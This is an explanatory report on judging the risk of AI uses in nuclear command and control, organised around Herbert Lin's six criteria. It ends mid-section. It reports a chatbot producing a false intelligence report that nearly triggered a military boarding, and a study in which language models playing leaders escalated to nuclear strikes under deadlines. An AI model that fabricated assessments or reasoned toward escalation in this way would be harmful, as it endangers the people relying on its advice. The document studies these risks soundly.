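# Criteria for rating the risk of military AI, especially in nuclear command and control

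## Nuclear command and control, and the six criteria

Nuclear command and control, or NC2, is the set of functions by which a state manages its nuclear weapons, plans for their use, watches for threats, decides whether to use the weapons and directs the forces that would carry out the decision. Computers already do much of this work, and armed forces are now considering where artificial intelligence (AI) might do more of it. Possible uses range from auto-complete in a word processor to software that would advise a president that an attack is under way. Hardly anyone objects to auto-complete, and no one seriously proposes letting a machine make the launch decision. People disagree about the many uses in between, and about how to tell which are tolerable and which are reckless.

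### NC2, NC3 and the five functions

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) explains that US doctrine distinguishes between NC2 and NC3, two terms that writers on the subject often confuse. NC2 (nuclear command and control) is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations. NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications) is the people, procedures, facilities and equipment used to exercise that authority. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems. The boundary of NC3 is hard to draw because, according to Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general, a "staggering number" of ordinary military networks and sensors feed into the nuclear ones or could do so.

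The system must meet two competing demands, which Hays (2026) calls the "always/never rule" in *On the Precipice*, a study of NC3 modernisation for the Federation of American Scientists. The weapons must always work exactly as the president orders, and must never work without the president's explicit authorisation. According to Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, the national leader's order travels down a human chain of command in every known arrangement; there is no literal button. The people in that chain are supposed to get a valid order to the launch crews and stop anything else from reaching them. Leaders might have days or weeks to deliberate, or only minutes if the state practises launch on warning, which means launching when sensors report an attack, before any weapon has landed.

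US doctrine divides NC2 into five functions, and each offers some opening for AI.

| Function | What it covers | A possible use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Force management | Assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying nuclear forces | Predictive maintenance: forecasting when a missile part will fail, so that crews replace it just beforehand |
| Planning | Developing and revising plans for the use of nuclear weapons | Working out, before any conflict, the best flight path for a cruise missile |
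| Situation monitoring | Collecting, assessing and passing on information about forces, possible targets and world events | Combining readings from many sensors that could signal an incoming air attack |
| Decision-making | Assessment, review and consultation on the use of nuclear weapons | Offering a commander courses of action, that is, recommended sets of military steps |
| Force direction | Implementing decisions to execute or terminate a strike, or to destroy or disable weapons | Watching the networks that carry orders for signs of a cyberattack |

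Force direction is hard to illustrate in the table because it mostly means carrying out an order, the part that people least want to hand to software. The example given is therefore about protecting the order in transit. Work of roughly that kind is under way. Scharre and Depp, interviewed by War on the Rocks (2026), mention the use of AI in NC3 cybersecurity.

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's statement of nuclear policy, gives another list of five tasks for NC3: detecting and characterising an attack, adaptive planning, conferencing for presidential decisions, receiving and executing the president's orders, and managing and directing the forces. The two lists largely overlap, but this one includes attack warning as a separate item.

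### Machine learning and hand-written code

In conventional software, a programmer writes the instructions, and another programmer can in principle trace how an input led to an output. Machine learning, the approach behind most recent advances in AI, replaces written instructions with training. Developers run a large body of data through a model, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers on which its output depends, until they capture patterns in the data. The model then applies those parameters to new inputs. An advanced model has a vast number of parameters, and an engineer can inspect every one and still be unable to state the rule they form together. Lin adds that machine learning is fundamentally statistical, so it yields correlations. A model might match a radar track to past missile launches, but it cannot explain what caused the track without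 other techniques.

*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) notes that security planners have historically given priority to nuclear systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. In practice, this often meant deterministic systems, where the same input always produces the same output. An inspector can check rule-based missile-warning software against its rules, but has to rely mostly on test performance to assess a learned replacement.

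Machine learning, however, is still a way of programming an ordinary computer. The nuclear enterprise already uses computers everywhere, so AI could in principle go anywhere in it.

### AI in nuclear systems by late 2026

Lin wrote in 2025 that the public does not know how any specific nation uses AI for any specific NC2 purpose. Accounts published since then provide only some of the surrounding context.

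Two publications from September 2025 seem to contradict each other, but much of the difference is in terminology. Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intends to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. Mishra and Reiner, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, hold that automation and AI have been integral to nuclear operations for decades. They count rule-based software as AI, and early-warning systems rely on such software to identify a missile launch and its trajectory before human operators validate the result. Their more modern example is Pathfinder, a system at NORAD, the North American air defence command, that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into a single picture. Whether Pathfinder counts as AI in NC3 depends on where one draws the boundary of NC3, and Shanahan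 also considers it almost certain that AI will spread into nuclear-adjacent systems.

In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, told a Senate subcommittee that his command would use AI to speed up human decision-making. He also saw opportunities to bring it into the "nuclear systems architecture". That sounds like a general intention to integrate AI. Mishra and Reiner compare his testimony with the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which did not mention AI directly, and conclude that integration is gaining momentum.

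By June 2026, Scharre and Depp, who had written on AI and nuclear stability two years earlier, judged that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Department of Defense. The department was putting its effort mainly into planning, intelligence analysis, operations and back-office work. They gave NC3 cybersecurity as their example of nuclear work that continued.

Later reports describe work on new early-warning technology. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), a November article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes the existing US systems as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting the data. But the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing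 machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. These plans and development projects do not establish that a learned model is now part of the warning chain.

Official statements from 2026 are no more specific. According to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, Correll, Cotton's successor at Strategic Command, said that AI's presence in future conflict is no longer in question and that the task is to integrate it in a way that "preserves human judgment". He was speaking of sensing, planning, logistics and command and control in general.

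The most alarming account is The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*. It argues that AI is entering the systems used to predict an adversary's nuclear launch and to find what the United States could disable beforehand, an approach planners call "left of launch". It infers this from government documents, contracting records and commanders' remarks, so the argument deserves some caution. It is compatible with what Scharre and Depp say, since such prediction tools could develop in intelligence and missile defence, next to NC3, while the nuclear systems themselves change little. Nearly all the evidence on either side concerns the United States.

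### The promises of human control

Governments have said more about what they will not do. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons, and Cotton repeated the promise in 2025. The United Kingdom's 2022 defence AI strategy said that the country's nuclear weapons would remain under human political control at all times, however it used AI in its strategic systems.

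That July the two countries and France submitted a joint paper to the review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that contained a pledge close to the American one. Shanahan points out that the paper never mentions AI, though people often cite it as a commitment about AI. He also notes that an early draft of the US State Department's political declaration on military AI recommended the same practice to other governments, but the published version omitted that recommendation and every other reference to nuclear weapons.

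Hays quotes a statement of policy that Congress included in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. Under that policy, AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision.

China joined in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* called this the first step of its kind between the two countries, but said it was unclear whether further talks or action would follow. Later statements under Donald Trump were broader and vaguer. The Chinese summary of the September 2026 summit said that AI must stay under human control, without limiting this to nuclear weapons, and the two sides agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.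 Neither has any means of enforcement or verification, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. In the Chinese news agency's account, Xi said only that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

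The texts differ in scope. Biden and Xi spoke of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American and joint pledges also cover actions critical to "informing" that decision, which on a natural reading includes early warning. Lin, however, finds it unclear whether "the loop" extends to assessing warning data or to recommending targets and operations.

His main objection is that a command chain can keep the promise and still leave the national leader poorly placed to tell a sound recommendation from a mistaken one. In his example, a chain with no people in it processes data from satellites and radars and gives the leader a high-confidence recommendation. The leader then decides, so a human is in the loop and political control is intact. But the leader has no information except what the system has provided, and people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with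 too little checking.

A clerk who accepts a word processor's suggestion while typing a maintenance report is also in the loop. Both the clerk's software and the automated warning chain pass the test of having a human in the loop, so the test doesn't help a planner assess the uses in the table above.

Lin thinks phrases such as "meaningful human control" do somewhat better because they direct attention to what the human is supposed to do, though he concedes that nobody has a hard definition of "meaningful". The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise calls for turning a broad political principle into operational safeguards, through cooperative security agreements. Lin, however, concludes that states are very unlikely to reach acceptable agreements limiting AI in this field, because compliance is hard to verify. Satellites can photograph a missile silo but not the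 software running on a computer, and a determined state could disguise the purpose of its code even from on-site inspectors. That leaves each state to restrain itself, which requires a way to judge its own projects.

### Lin's six criteria

Herbert Lin is a physicist by training and a senior research scholar at Stanford University, where he also holds a fellowship in cyber policy and security at the Hoover Institution, as the Arms Control Association's *Mitigating the Risks of AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) records. He worked on defence policy and arms control for the House Armed Services Committee and sits on the Science and Security Board of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. His criteria appeared in the *Texas National Security Review* in 2025, under the fourth of five principles for thinking about AI and nuclear weapons. They apply to a single application, meaning one AI system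 put to one task in one place, rather than to AI as a whole. An application is less risky, on Lin's account, if one or more of these conditions hold:

1. Low stakes: a mistake by the system would have only minor consequences.
2. A civilian counterpart: the commercial world is pursuing the same application or something similar.
3. Time for review: people have long enough to examine the output before anyone acts on it.
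4. Ground truth: an independent record of the right answer exists, against which users can mark the output right or wrong.
5. Separability: the rest of the system keeps working competently when the AI part fails or an operator switches it off.
6. Damage limitation: some mechanism independent of the AI can detect a failure and head off its worst consequences.

The more of the six criteria an application meets, the stronger the case for it. Lin does not weight the criteria or set a pass mark. Some other proposals ask for a calculated probability of accidental launch, but his does not. He holds that the criteria measure different things and cannot share a single scale, so policymakers have to judge relative risk by looking at which criteria are met.

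## What happens if the system is wrong

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* illustrates the first criterion, low stakes, by contrasting errors in predictive maintenance, which might cause minor inconvenience, with errors in recommending a course of action, which could have far-reaching effects. Lin gives no procedure for placing the many applications between these two. One way is to trace what a wrong output feeds into, who acts on it, what that action can cause and whether anyone can undo it.

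### Following an error to its consequences

Suppose a model forecasts when a missile component will fail, and a maintenance planner uses the forecast to schedule a crew to replace it. If the forecast is too early, the crew discards a usable part and takes the missile out of service unnecessarily. If it is too late, the part fails first and the missile is unavailable until the crew repairs it. Either error costs some money and somewhat reduces readiness, and ordinary maintenance corrects it.

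Some parts, though, can fail in more dangerous ways than by shutting down. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*, an article by the MIT researchers Natalie Montoya and R. Scott Kemp, describes two cases. In January 1984 a guidance computer malfunctioned in a US Minuteman III missile that sat in an underground silo and carried three nuclear warheads. Operators received a message that it was entering its launch sequence on its own, and security forces parked a truck on the silo lid to keep the missile in. The officer in charge later denied that there had been a real risk. In June 1980 a failed chip made screens at NORAD show 200 incoming missiles where they should have shown 000.

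Neither case involved AI. But a forecast that left such a part in service too long could cause much more than inconvenience, so an assessor can't give "predictive maintenance" a single rating. Forecasting wear on a silo's ventilation fan and forecasting the failure of a warning computer are different applications. The number of missiles also matters, because the United States has about 400 of this type, and a model that had learned a wrong pattern about a shared component could repeat its error across all of them at once.

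A wrong recommendation can lead to harm in fewer steps. Suppose a commander in a crisis asks software for options, and the top one is based on a misreading of what the opponent's forces are doing. The commander accepts it and gives orders, perhaps to disperse bombers or to strike a radar station. The commander can recall the bombers, but the opponent may already have raised its own alert in response, and nobody can undo the strike. By the time someone discovers the mistake, it has changed the situation that the software was assessing.

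AI outside nuclear command and control can also add to nuclear risk. Lin imagines an AI with the authority to launch non-nuclear attacks on satellites that supply targeting data for conventional weapons. If those satellites also support nuclear forces, the side that loses them could see the attack as a strategic threat.

Tracing where a tool's output goes is slow in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) cites estimates that NC3 comprises more than 200 separate ground, space and airborne systems, spread across the armed services. The team that builds a tool for one of these systems may not know everywhere its output goes.

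### The same error under two nuclear postures

How much harm an error can do depends partly on which weapons a state has and how it plans to use them. So Lin's second principle is that nobody should assess AI in NC2 without considering the state's nuclear posture, by which he means its force structure, command arrangements, doctrine and strategic priorities.

On 9 November 1979, NORAD had a false alarm because a training tape was running by mistake on a live computer. The warning system showed first 250 and then 2,200 Soviet missiles on their way. Lin thinks that an AI integrating all the sensor data would almost certainly have judged the attack to be real, because a realistic tape supplies the same data as a real attack. Someone had to look beyond the sensor data to recognise the error.

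Two states could install the same warning software but have different nuclear forces and plans. One might keep its weapons in silos that an enemy could destroy and plan to launch on warning, while the other might keep them on submarines at sea and plan to retaliate only after an attack.

| Error | Vulnerable silos, launch on warning | Submarines, retaliation after an attack |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | The leader may order a launch before anyone finds the error, and so start a nuclear war by mistake | The leader can wait; nothing lands, and the alarm proves false |
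| Missed attack | The enemy destroys much of the force in its silos | The submarines survive and can still retaliate |

The software and its error rate are the same in both columns. The second state still runs some risk, since an opponent might see it go on alert after a false alarm and raise its own alert level. But the second state's leader doesn't have to rely entirely on the warning being right. Lin observes that a state could reduce the danger from false indications by giving up its vulnerable silo missiles, though he takes no position on whether the United States should.

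### Where the United States falls

The United States has both kinds of force, and specialists disagree about which column fits it better. Under an option that officials call "launch under attack", the president could fire the silo missiles once several sensors indicate an attack. According to the Arms Control Association's *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers*, the military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser argued in 1979 that the warning systems were "just not good enough" and pressed for the option to be withdrawn. It remains available for the Minuteman III, and the planned replacement, the Sentinel, would also have it. However, the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review said that the United States does not rely on this capability for a credible response.

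Montoya and Kemp want to abolish the option. To support their case, they simulated four Russian attacks on the 400 silos, running each one 10,000 times and assuming that every Russian missile worked perfectly. About 205 US missiles survived when Russia aimed one warhead at each silo, and about 102 survived when it fired every ballistic missile it had deployed.

Montoya and Kemp argue that 102 surviving missiles would be enough. They estimate that in a full US launch, planners would aim two warheads at each of Russia's 126 silos and four at each of its 12 nuclear bases, which would use 300 missiles and leave 100 for all other targets. After an all-out Russian attack, those silos and bases would no longer be worth hitting, so the 102 surviving missiles could cover the targets planned for the 100. The United States would also have about 1,000 warheads on submarine missiles. Montoya and Kemp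 conclude that, because the United States would retaliate against a real attack in any case, the option makes a launch more likely only when the warning is false.

In *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, published in War on the Rocks, Adam Lowther and Derek Williams reply that launch under attack is an option, not a doctrine, and that its main purpose is to deter. They argue that a Russian planner who can't be sure of destroying the missiles in their silos has to commit a very large force to the first strike. If the missiles were off alert, Russia could strike, check the damage by satellite and strike again at any that survived. Lowther and Williams also doubt that the rest of the force would survive intact, because even conventional missiles could hit submarines in port and bombers on the ground. They point out that another layer of the system caught every past false alarm.

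They have a good point about deterrence, which works before any warning arrives and which the simulation can't capture. Their point about false alarms is less useful for judging the stakes of a warning error. If other layers have always caught the mistake, that is a reason to think a mistaken launch unlikely, but the launch would be just as catastrophic. An assessor rating a US warning tool should therefore treat its stakes as high as long as the president has the option, and consider the other layers separately, as a way to limit the damage.

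A state could lower those stakes without scrapping any missiles. A third article for War on the Rocks recommends a "decide-under-attack" posture, in which the president would act deliberately on evidence of an attack instead of rushing to decide.

### Ratings that go out of date

A change in nuclear posture can change the stakes of an application's errors even if its software stays the same. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), the Pentagon is planning revisions that would put more emphasis on tactical nuclear weapons and limited strikes in regional wars, and might put less on destroying an enemy's nuclear forces before it can use them. If this happens, software that ranks options for a regional commander could include nuclear options more often. An assessor who had rated it as a conventional planning aid would need to rate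 it again.

An adversary's technology can have the same effect. The submarine state in the table is safe only while its submarines stay hidden, and Lin warns that an adversary with AI and better sensors might find them. Montoya and Kemp saw no evidence that US submarines were becoming vulnerable, but Lowther and Williams thought that underwater drones, passive sonar and faster analysis of satellite data were already making them harder to hide.

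Some Chinese researchers have a similar worry about land-based missiles. Al Bayan's *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر.. «خوارزميات» واشنطن تزلزل الردع النووي*, an Arabic-language article, relays a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies. Some fear that American AI could find and track China's missiles so well that China's leaders would have to choose between launching on warning and risking the whole arsenal. This is a second-hand account of what researchers fear, so it is weak evidence of what China will do. If they are right, an American intelligence tool would make every error in China's warning system more dangerous.

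### Low-stakes tasks with high-stakes effects

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarises a workshop of 30 specialists, notes that situation monitoring includes telling decision-makers how ready the forces are. A maintenance forecast that a part is about to fail could therefore change which missiles count as ready, as well as when they are repaired. If a faulty model marked a tenth of the silo force as due for repair, 40 missiles would no longer count as ready. Someone would probably query that figure in peacetime, but in a crisis, a leader who believed the force was weaker than it was might feel more pressure to use it early. If the model instead missed real faults, the leader would be counting on missiles that couldn't fly.

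Something like this seems to have happened outside the nuclear system in the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that falsely claimed a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. According to CNN's account, as summarised in Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*, an analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. By the time officials discovered the mistake, aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship.

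The account rests on unnamed sources, and neither the command nor the Pentagon has commented officially. If it is accurate, the AI answered a question about a manifest and formatted a document. Both jobs sound clerical, and someone rating either by its description would have called it low-stakes. The danger arose when people further along took the result for an ordinary intelligence report and acted on it.

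AI used for a routine task can also do harm when its output is correct. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* considers models of how warheads age, which help the Department of Energy maintain the stockpile. It rates their operational risk below that of early warning or decision support, but adds that an insufficiently secure model could leak technical data about nuclear weapons. Such a leak can't be undone, and an assessor who considers only the effects of wrong output will miss this risk.

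Ratings of early warning show how easily people confuse familiar technology with low stakes. The memo treats early warning as having much higher stakes than warhead modelling, but the Federation of American Scientists workshop summary lists it among the "low-stakes" uses, in the form of rule-based software that merges several streams of data. Participants saw more risk in such uses when they considered adding generative AI, which produces new text or images. That is a reasonable view of how likely each kind of software is to fail, but a false report of an attack can cause the same war whichever kind produced it.

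### How far experience carries over

Lin recommends low-stakes tasks partly because they let armed forces gain experience and refine their systems before trying anything more dangerous. Some of that experience should carry over to riskier uses. An organisation that has run a maintenance model for several years will know more about buying and securing such systems, managing their data and noticing when their performance declines.

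Success in predicting maintenance may not carry over to attack warning, because a maintenance model can learn from many similar part failures, while an attack-warning model would have to recognise an event that has never happened. The Federation of American Scientists workshop papers note that AI systems often perform poorly when conditions differ from those in their training data. An officer facing an apparent attack may also treat a model's output very differently from a technician reading a routine forecast, which is why the Federation of American Scientists memo calls for tests with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure.

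Good experience could even do harm, because crews who have found the maintenance model right for years may place the same trust in a warning tool that hasn't been shown to be reliable. Workshop participants also worried that people's skills would decline as they relied more on machines. Success on low-stakes tasks is therefore a reason to begin testing a higher-stakes application, but only weak evidence that it will work.

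### Why low stakes cannot decide alone

A criterion based only on low stakes would allow AI in most maintenance and office work but exclude nearly everything that might help a leader in a crisis. Information helps in a crisis because it can change the leader's decision, so wrong information can do enormous harm when that decision is about nuclear weapons.

AI might also improve warning. Agahi thinks that advances in AI could improve how warning systems process, verify and present information, and Lin concedes that AI could help resolve conflicting signals faster. Warning would still be high-stakes without AI, since the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came from ordinary computers and the people running them. A fair assessment would compare an AI system with the arrangement it replaces. The workshop summary recommends also comparing it with changes that need no AI, such as a change of doctrine.

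The criterion also doesn't help to choose between two applications when both have high stakes. For example, one tool might check whether training data is running on a live warning computer, and another might give the president a probability that an attack is under way. A mistake by either could be disastrous, because the first might classify a real attack as an exercise and the second might give a high probability to an attack that isn't happening. But an officer can check the first tool's answer by looking at what is loaded on the computer, while the president has no comparable way to check the second tool's answer.

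## Pre-planned and real-time use

Lin's third criterion is whether people have enough time to examine an output before anyone acts on it. His example in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* is target selection. If software proposes targets in advance, planners can evaluate and validate each one, but if it proposes them in real time, someone has to decide at once, without thorough oversight. Lin would consider the real-time use riskier, even if the same model did both jobs.

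### Choosing targets in advance and on the spot

States have long chosen nuclear targets in advance. The first integrated US war plan, which President Eisenhower approved in the autumn of 1960, contained ready-made options for massive attacks on the most threatening Soviet targets, according to a National Security Archive history. If an AI system helping with such a plan mistook a warehouse for a command post, an analyst could order new satellite pictures, ask a colleague and remove the building from the list before any crisis.

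Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe a different approach, adaptive targeting, in which the target list changes as new intelligence arrives. Traditional planning software worked with fixed flight profiles and predetermined logistics, whereas AI tools could keep generating and re-ranking strike options during a crisis. Saltini and colleagues expect targeting officers to approve each change before it is carried out, but the officers would be checking it during the crisis.

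### A missile warning, minute by minute

Missile warning leaves the least time for review. Land-based missiles fired by Russia at US silos would land in about 30 minutes, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit organisation.

**Detection.** In a timeline by the disarmament group Global Zero (2020), a US infrared satellite detects a missile's hot exhaust plume one minute after launch. The missile's engines burn for four to seven minutes. The satellite immediately sends its data to warning teams at NORAD, Strategic Command and the Pentagon.

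**Assessment.** The US system raises an alert only when at least two independent kinds of sensor have detected the threat, so a satellite detection needs confirmation, for example from ground radar. Software calculates where each missile is heading and when it will arrive, while analysts check whether the alarm is genuine.

The president joins an emergency conference call with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military advisers. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), these advisers would describe and assess the possible attack, and the head of Strategic Command would explain the options for retaliation.

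Only the president can order a launch. According to The Japan Times (2017), Bruce Blair, a disarmament specialist and former launch officer, estimated that the president would have at most ten minutes to decide whether to fire the silo missiles.

The order goes out within minutes, and nobody can countermand it afterwards. A 1975 RAND report published by the National Security Archive (2019) estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. The president would then have to decide by about minute 23. Another NTI page puts the time needed to launch land-based missiles at only two minutes, which moves the deadline to about minute 28.

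The same page gives 12 minutes for launching US submarine missiles, but submarines hidden at sea don't have to fire before the incoming warheads land. Incoming submarine missiles are a greater problem because a submarine near the coast can fire from much closer. If its missile took 15 minutes to arrive, a decision would be needed by minute eight, based on the RAND figure. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* notes that the United States has coastal radars to detect such missiles. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the US government, considers an attack aimed at the national leadership the most worrying case for decision time.

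AI could have a part in most of these steps. The times below are for land-based missiles and combine Blair's estimate with RAND's.

| Step | Time after launch | Where AI might sit |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | About minute 1 | Distinguishing a launch from normal activity |
| Assessment | Until about minute 13 | Combining sensor data, separating warheads from decoys |
| Conference and decision | About minutes 13 to 23 | Suggesting courses of action; the decision stays with the president |
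| Order | From about minute 23 | Routing the message around damaged or jammed links |

### Whether faster software gives leaders more time

If software settled conflicting signals sooner, the president could join the conference earlier. Lin thinks AI could do this, though he also warns that it could produce more false indications of attack. The Institute for Defense Analyses suggests easing time pressure with better sensors and better tools for presenting information to a president. Saving three minutes in assessment would extend Blair's ten minutes to 13, because the incoming missiles' flight time sets the deadline. But software can't remove the wait for a second sensor, since a ground radar can't detect a missile until it comes into view.

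Other writers expect AI to shorten the time for decisions. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites James Johnson's argument that compressed timelines and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the careful signalling on which nuclear stability depends. Recent conventional warfare offers some support. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* relays a Washington Post report, based on military sources, that AI had turned weeks of battle planning against Iran into real-time operations. If so, commanders used the time saved to act sooner and had less time for review than before.

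Both claims can be right, at different stages of a crisis. Once missiles are in the air, their arrival time is fixed, so faster assessment gives the president more time to decide, unless officials fill that time with more options and briefings. In the days before a launch, there is no fixed deadline. Each side has to guess how soon the other will move, and if both have fast planning tools, neither can safely use the saved time to reflect. Fast tools also let planners postpone choices they once had to make in advance. Adaptive targeting, for example, moves work from peacetime into the crisis.

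### Deadlines in simulated nuclear crises

Payne, who teaches strategy at King's College London, studied how language models behave in a nuclear crisis, with and without a deadline. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns.

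On every turn, each player assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action that didn't have to match it. Both players chose at the same time from 30 options. Payne gave each option a score that the models could not see. Announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration scored 125, a tactical nuclear strike on a military target 450, and a nuclear attack on the capital and population centres 1,000. The player who escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright.

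Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn maximum. The other 12 had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns, when the side holding more territory would win. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under the two conditions:

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Median of its highest score in each game | 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) | 900 (between a threat against major cities and a final warning) |
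| Games in which it reached 450 or more | 17% | 100% |
| Wins against the other two models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

In one game, one model was behind on the last turn, reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", and ordered a limited nuclear strike. Claude's median peak escalation, by contrast, was about 850 both with and without a deadline, so models can also escalate without one.

Press accounts have confused threats with strikes. Computer Weekly opened its report by saying that the models launched nuclear strikes in 95% of the simulated crises. In Payne's main results, 95% is the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as alerts and threats. The confusion comes partly from the paper itself, which elsewhere gives 95% as the share of games with tactical nuclear use, meaning a score of 450 or more. Two options above 450, at 850 and 950, are threats with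 no weapon fired, so the share of games with an actual strike may be lower. Claude reached 450 or more in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice through random accidents, which the simulation included to sometimes escalate nuclear actions. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and several tactical strikes in the other.

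Payne acknowledges that twenty-one games are too few for firm statistics. He also can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories that came with them. One deadline scenario told the players that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced annihilation, which could produce escalation even without a time limit. Payne thinks the deadline matters more, because each model behaved consistently across different scenarios. The deadlines were counted in turns, so the models did not have to reason any faster as the end approached. The games can show how a model chooses when it is running out of turns, but they provide little evidence of how it would choose with only minutes to decide.

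The games also cannot show how a president would use a model's advice, because the models played the leaders themselves, in a contest with a winner, and no human took part. But the results give testers a reason to vary the time frame, as Payne recommends. A model that gives restrained advice in an unhurried planning exercise might recommend a strike when its instructions include a deadline, which is when people have the least time to check its advice.

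### Automated retaliation

A system can be planned years ahead and still leave almost no time for review when it operates. One example is Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union built during the Cold War. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) explains that it would monitor for a nuclear attack on Soviet territory. If it could not establish a communications link with the top leadership, it would automatically pass launch authority to a lower-level official operating the system. It was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American first strike had killed the leaders.

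Perimeter's designers had time to examine its rules, but in a crisis no national leader would check whether the system had interpreted events correctly. Saltini and colleagues use the term "fail-deadly" for systems that treat a loss of communication as evidence of attack. Communication can fail because the leaders are dead, but also because equipment has broken. Perimeter kept an official in the chain who could question the signal, and a fully automatic version would remove that check.

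Schwartz and Horowitz cite two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who argue that the United States needs a similar dead hand to deter an attack on Washington. Schwartz and Horowitz worry more about a state using automation to coerce others. A leader's threat to launch a nuclear attack on another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation and break the norm against using nuclear weapons. But if a computer will carry out the threat, the target may doubt that the leader can back down.

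They tested this idea in a survey experiment, described in *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), with 800 British citizens recruited in September 2023. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on NATO countries, including the United Kingdom, that come to Estonia's aid. About half the sample read that the threat was automated and the rest that it was not. Schwartz and Horowitz also surveyed members of the UK parliament. They report that respondents found the automated threat more credible and were more willing to back down when faced with it. The result is only suggestive, because people answering a questionnaire don't face the consequences that a prime minister would. But it points to a difficulty for Lin's criterion, which is based on the idea that any sensible state would want time for review. A state that wants to coerce others may choose automation precisely because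 it removes the chance to reconsider.

### Plans that go stale

Ordinary plans have a milder version of the same problem. A planner might spend weeks checking a cruise missile's route around known air defences, but even a sound check would no longer apply if the defender moved a radar the following month. Adaptive targeting is meant to solve this, and a state that refused all real-time updates would sometimes fire at the wrong place.

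Planners could check the route again shortly before use, and would then have only the changes to examine under pressure. But if software proposes a new route at that point, people have only the remaining minutes to check it, however long they spent on the old one.

### The time from output to irreversible act

An assessor should therefore measure the time between a system's output and the first irreversible act that depends on it. For a target chosen in peacetime, that time could be years, unless software revises the choice during a crisis. For Perimeter, the relevant output is the finding that an attack has occurred and the leaders are silent, and the time runs from that finding to the launch.

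The time available to check a missile warning depends on what the president intends to do. Launching the silo missiles early is only one option, as the Heritage Foundation's *Our ICBMs Are Not On “Hair Trigger” Alert* also points out. A president who wants to launch them before the warheads land has the ten minutes that Blair described, or less, while waiting for the warheads to land allows more time.

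The same software may need one rating for planning and another for real-time use. For example, a targeting model could easily meet Lin's third criterion when it proposes a list of targets for next year's war plan, but fail it when a commander uses it to revise the list during an attack.

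## Whether human review can catch an error

Time for review helps only if the reviewer can find the mistake. A president who has an hour to study a warning but can read only the software's own summary is hardly better off than one who has ten minutes.

### What a reviewer needs

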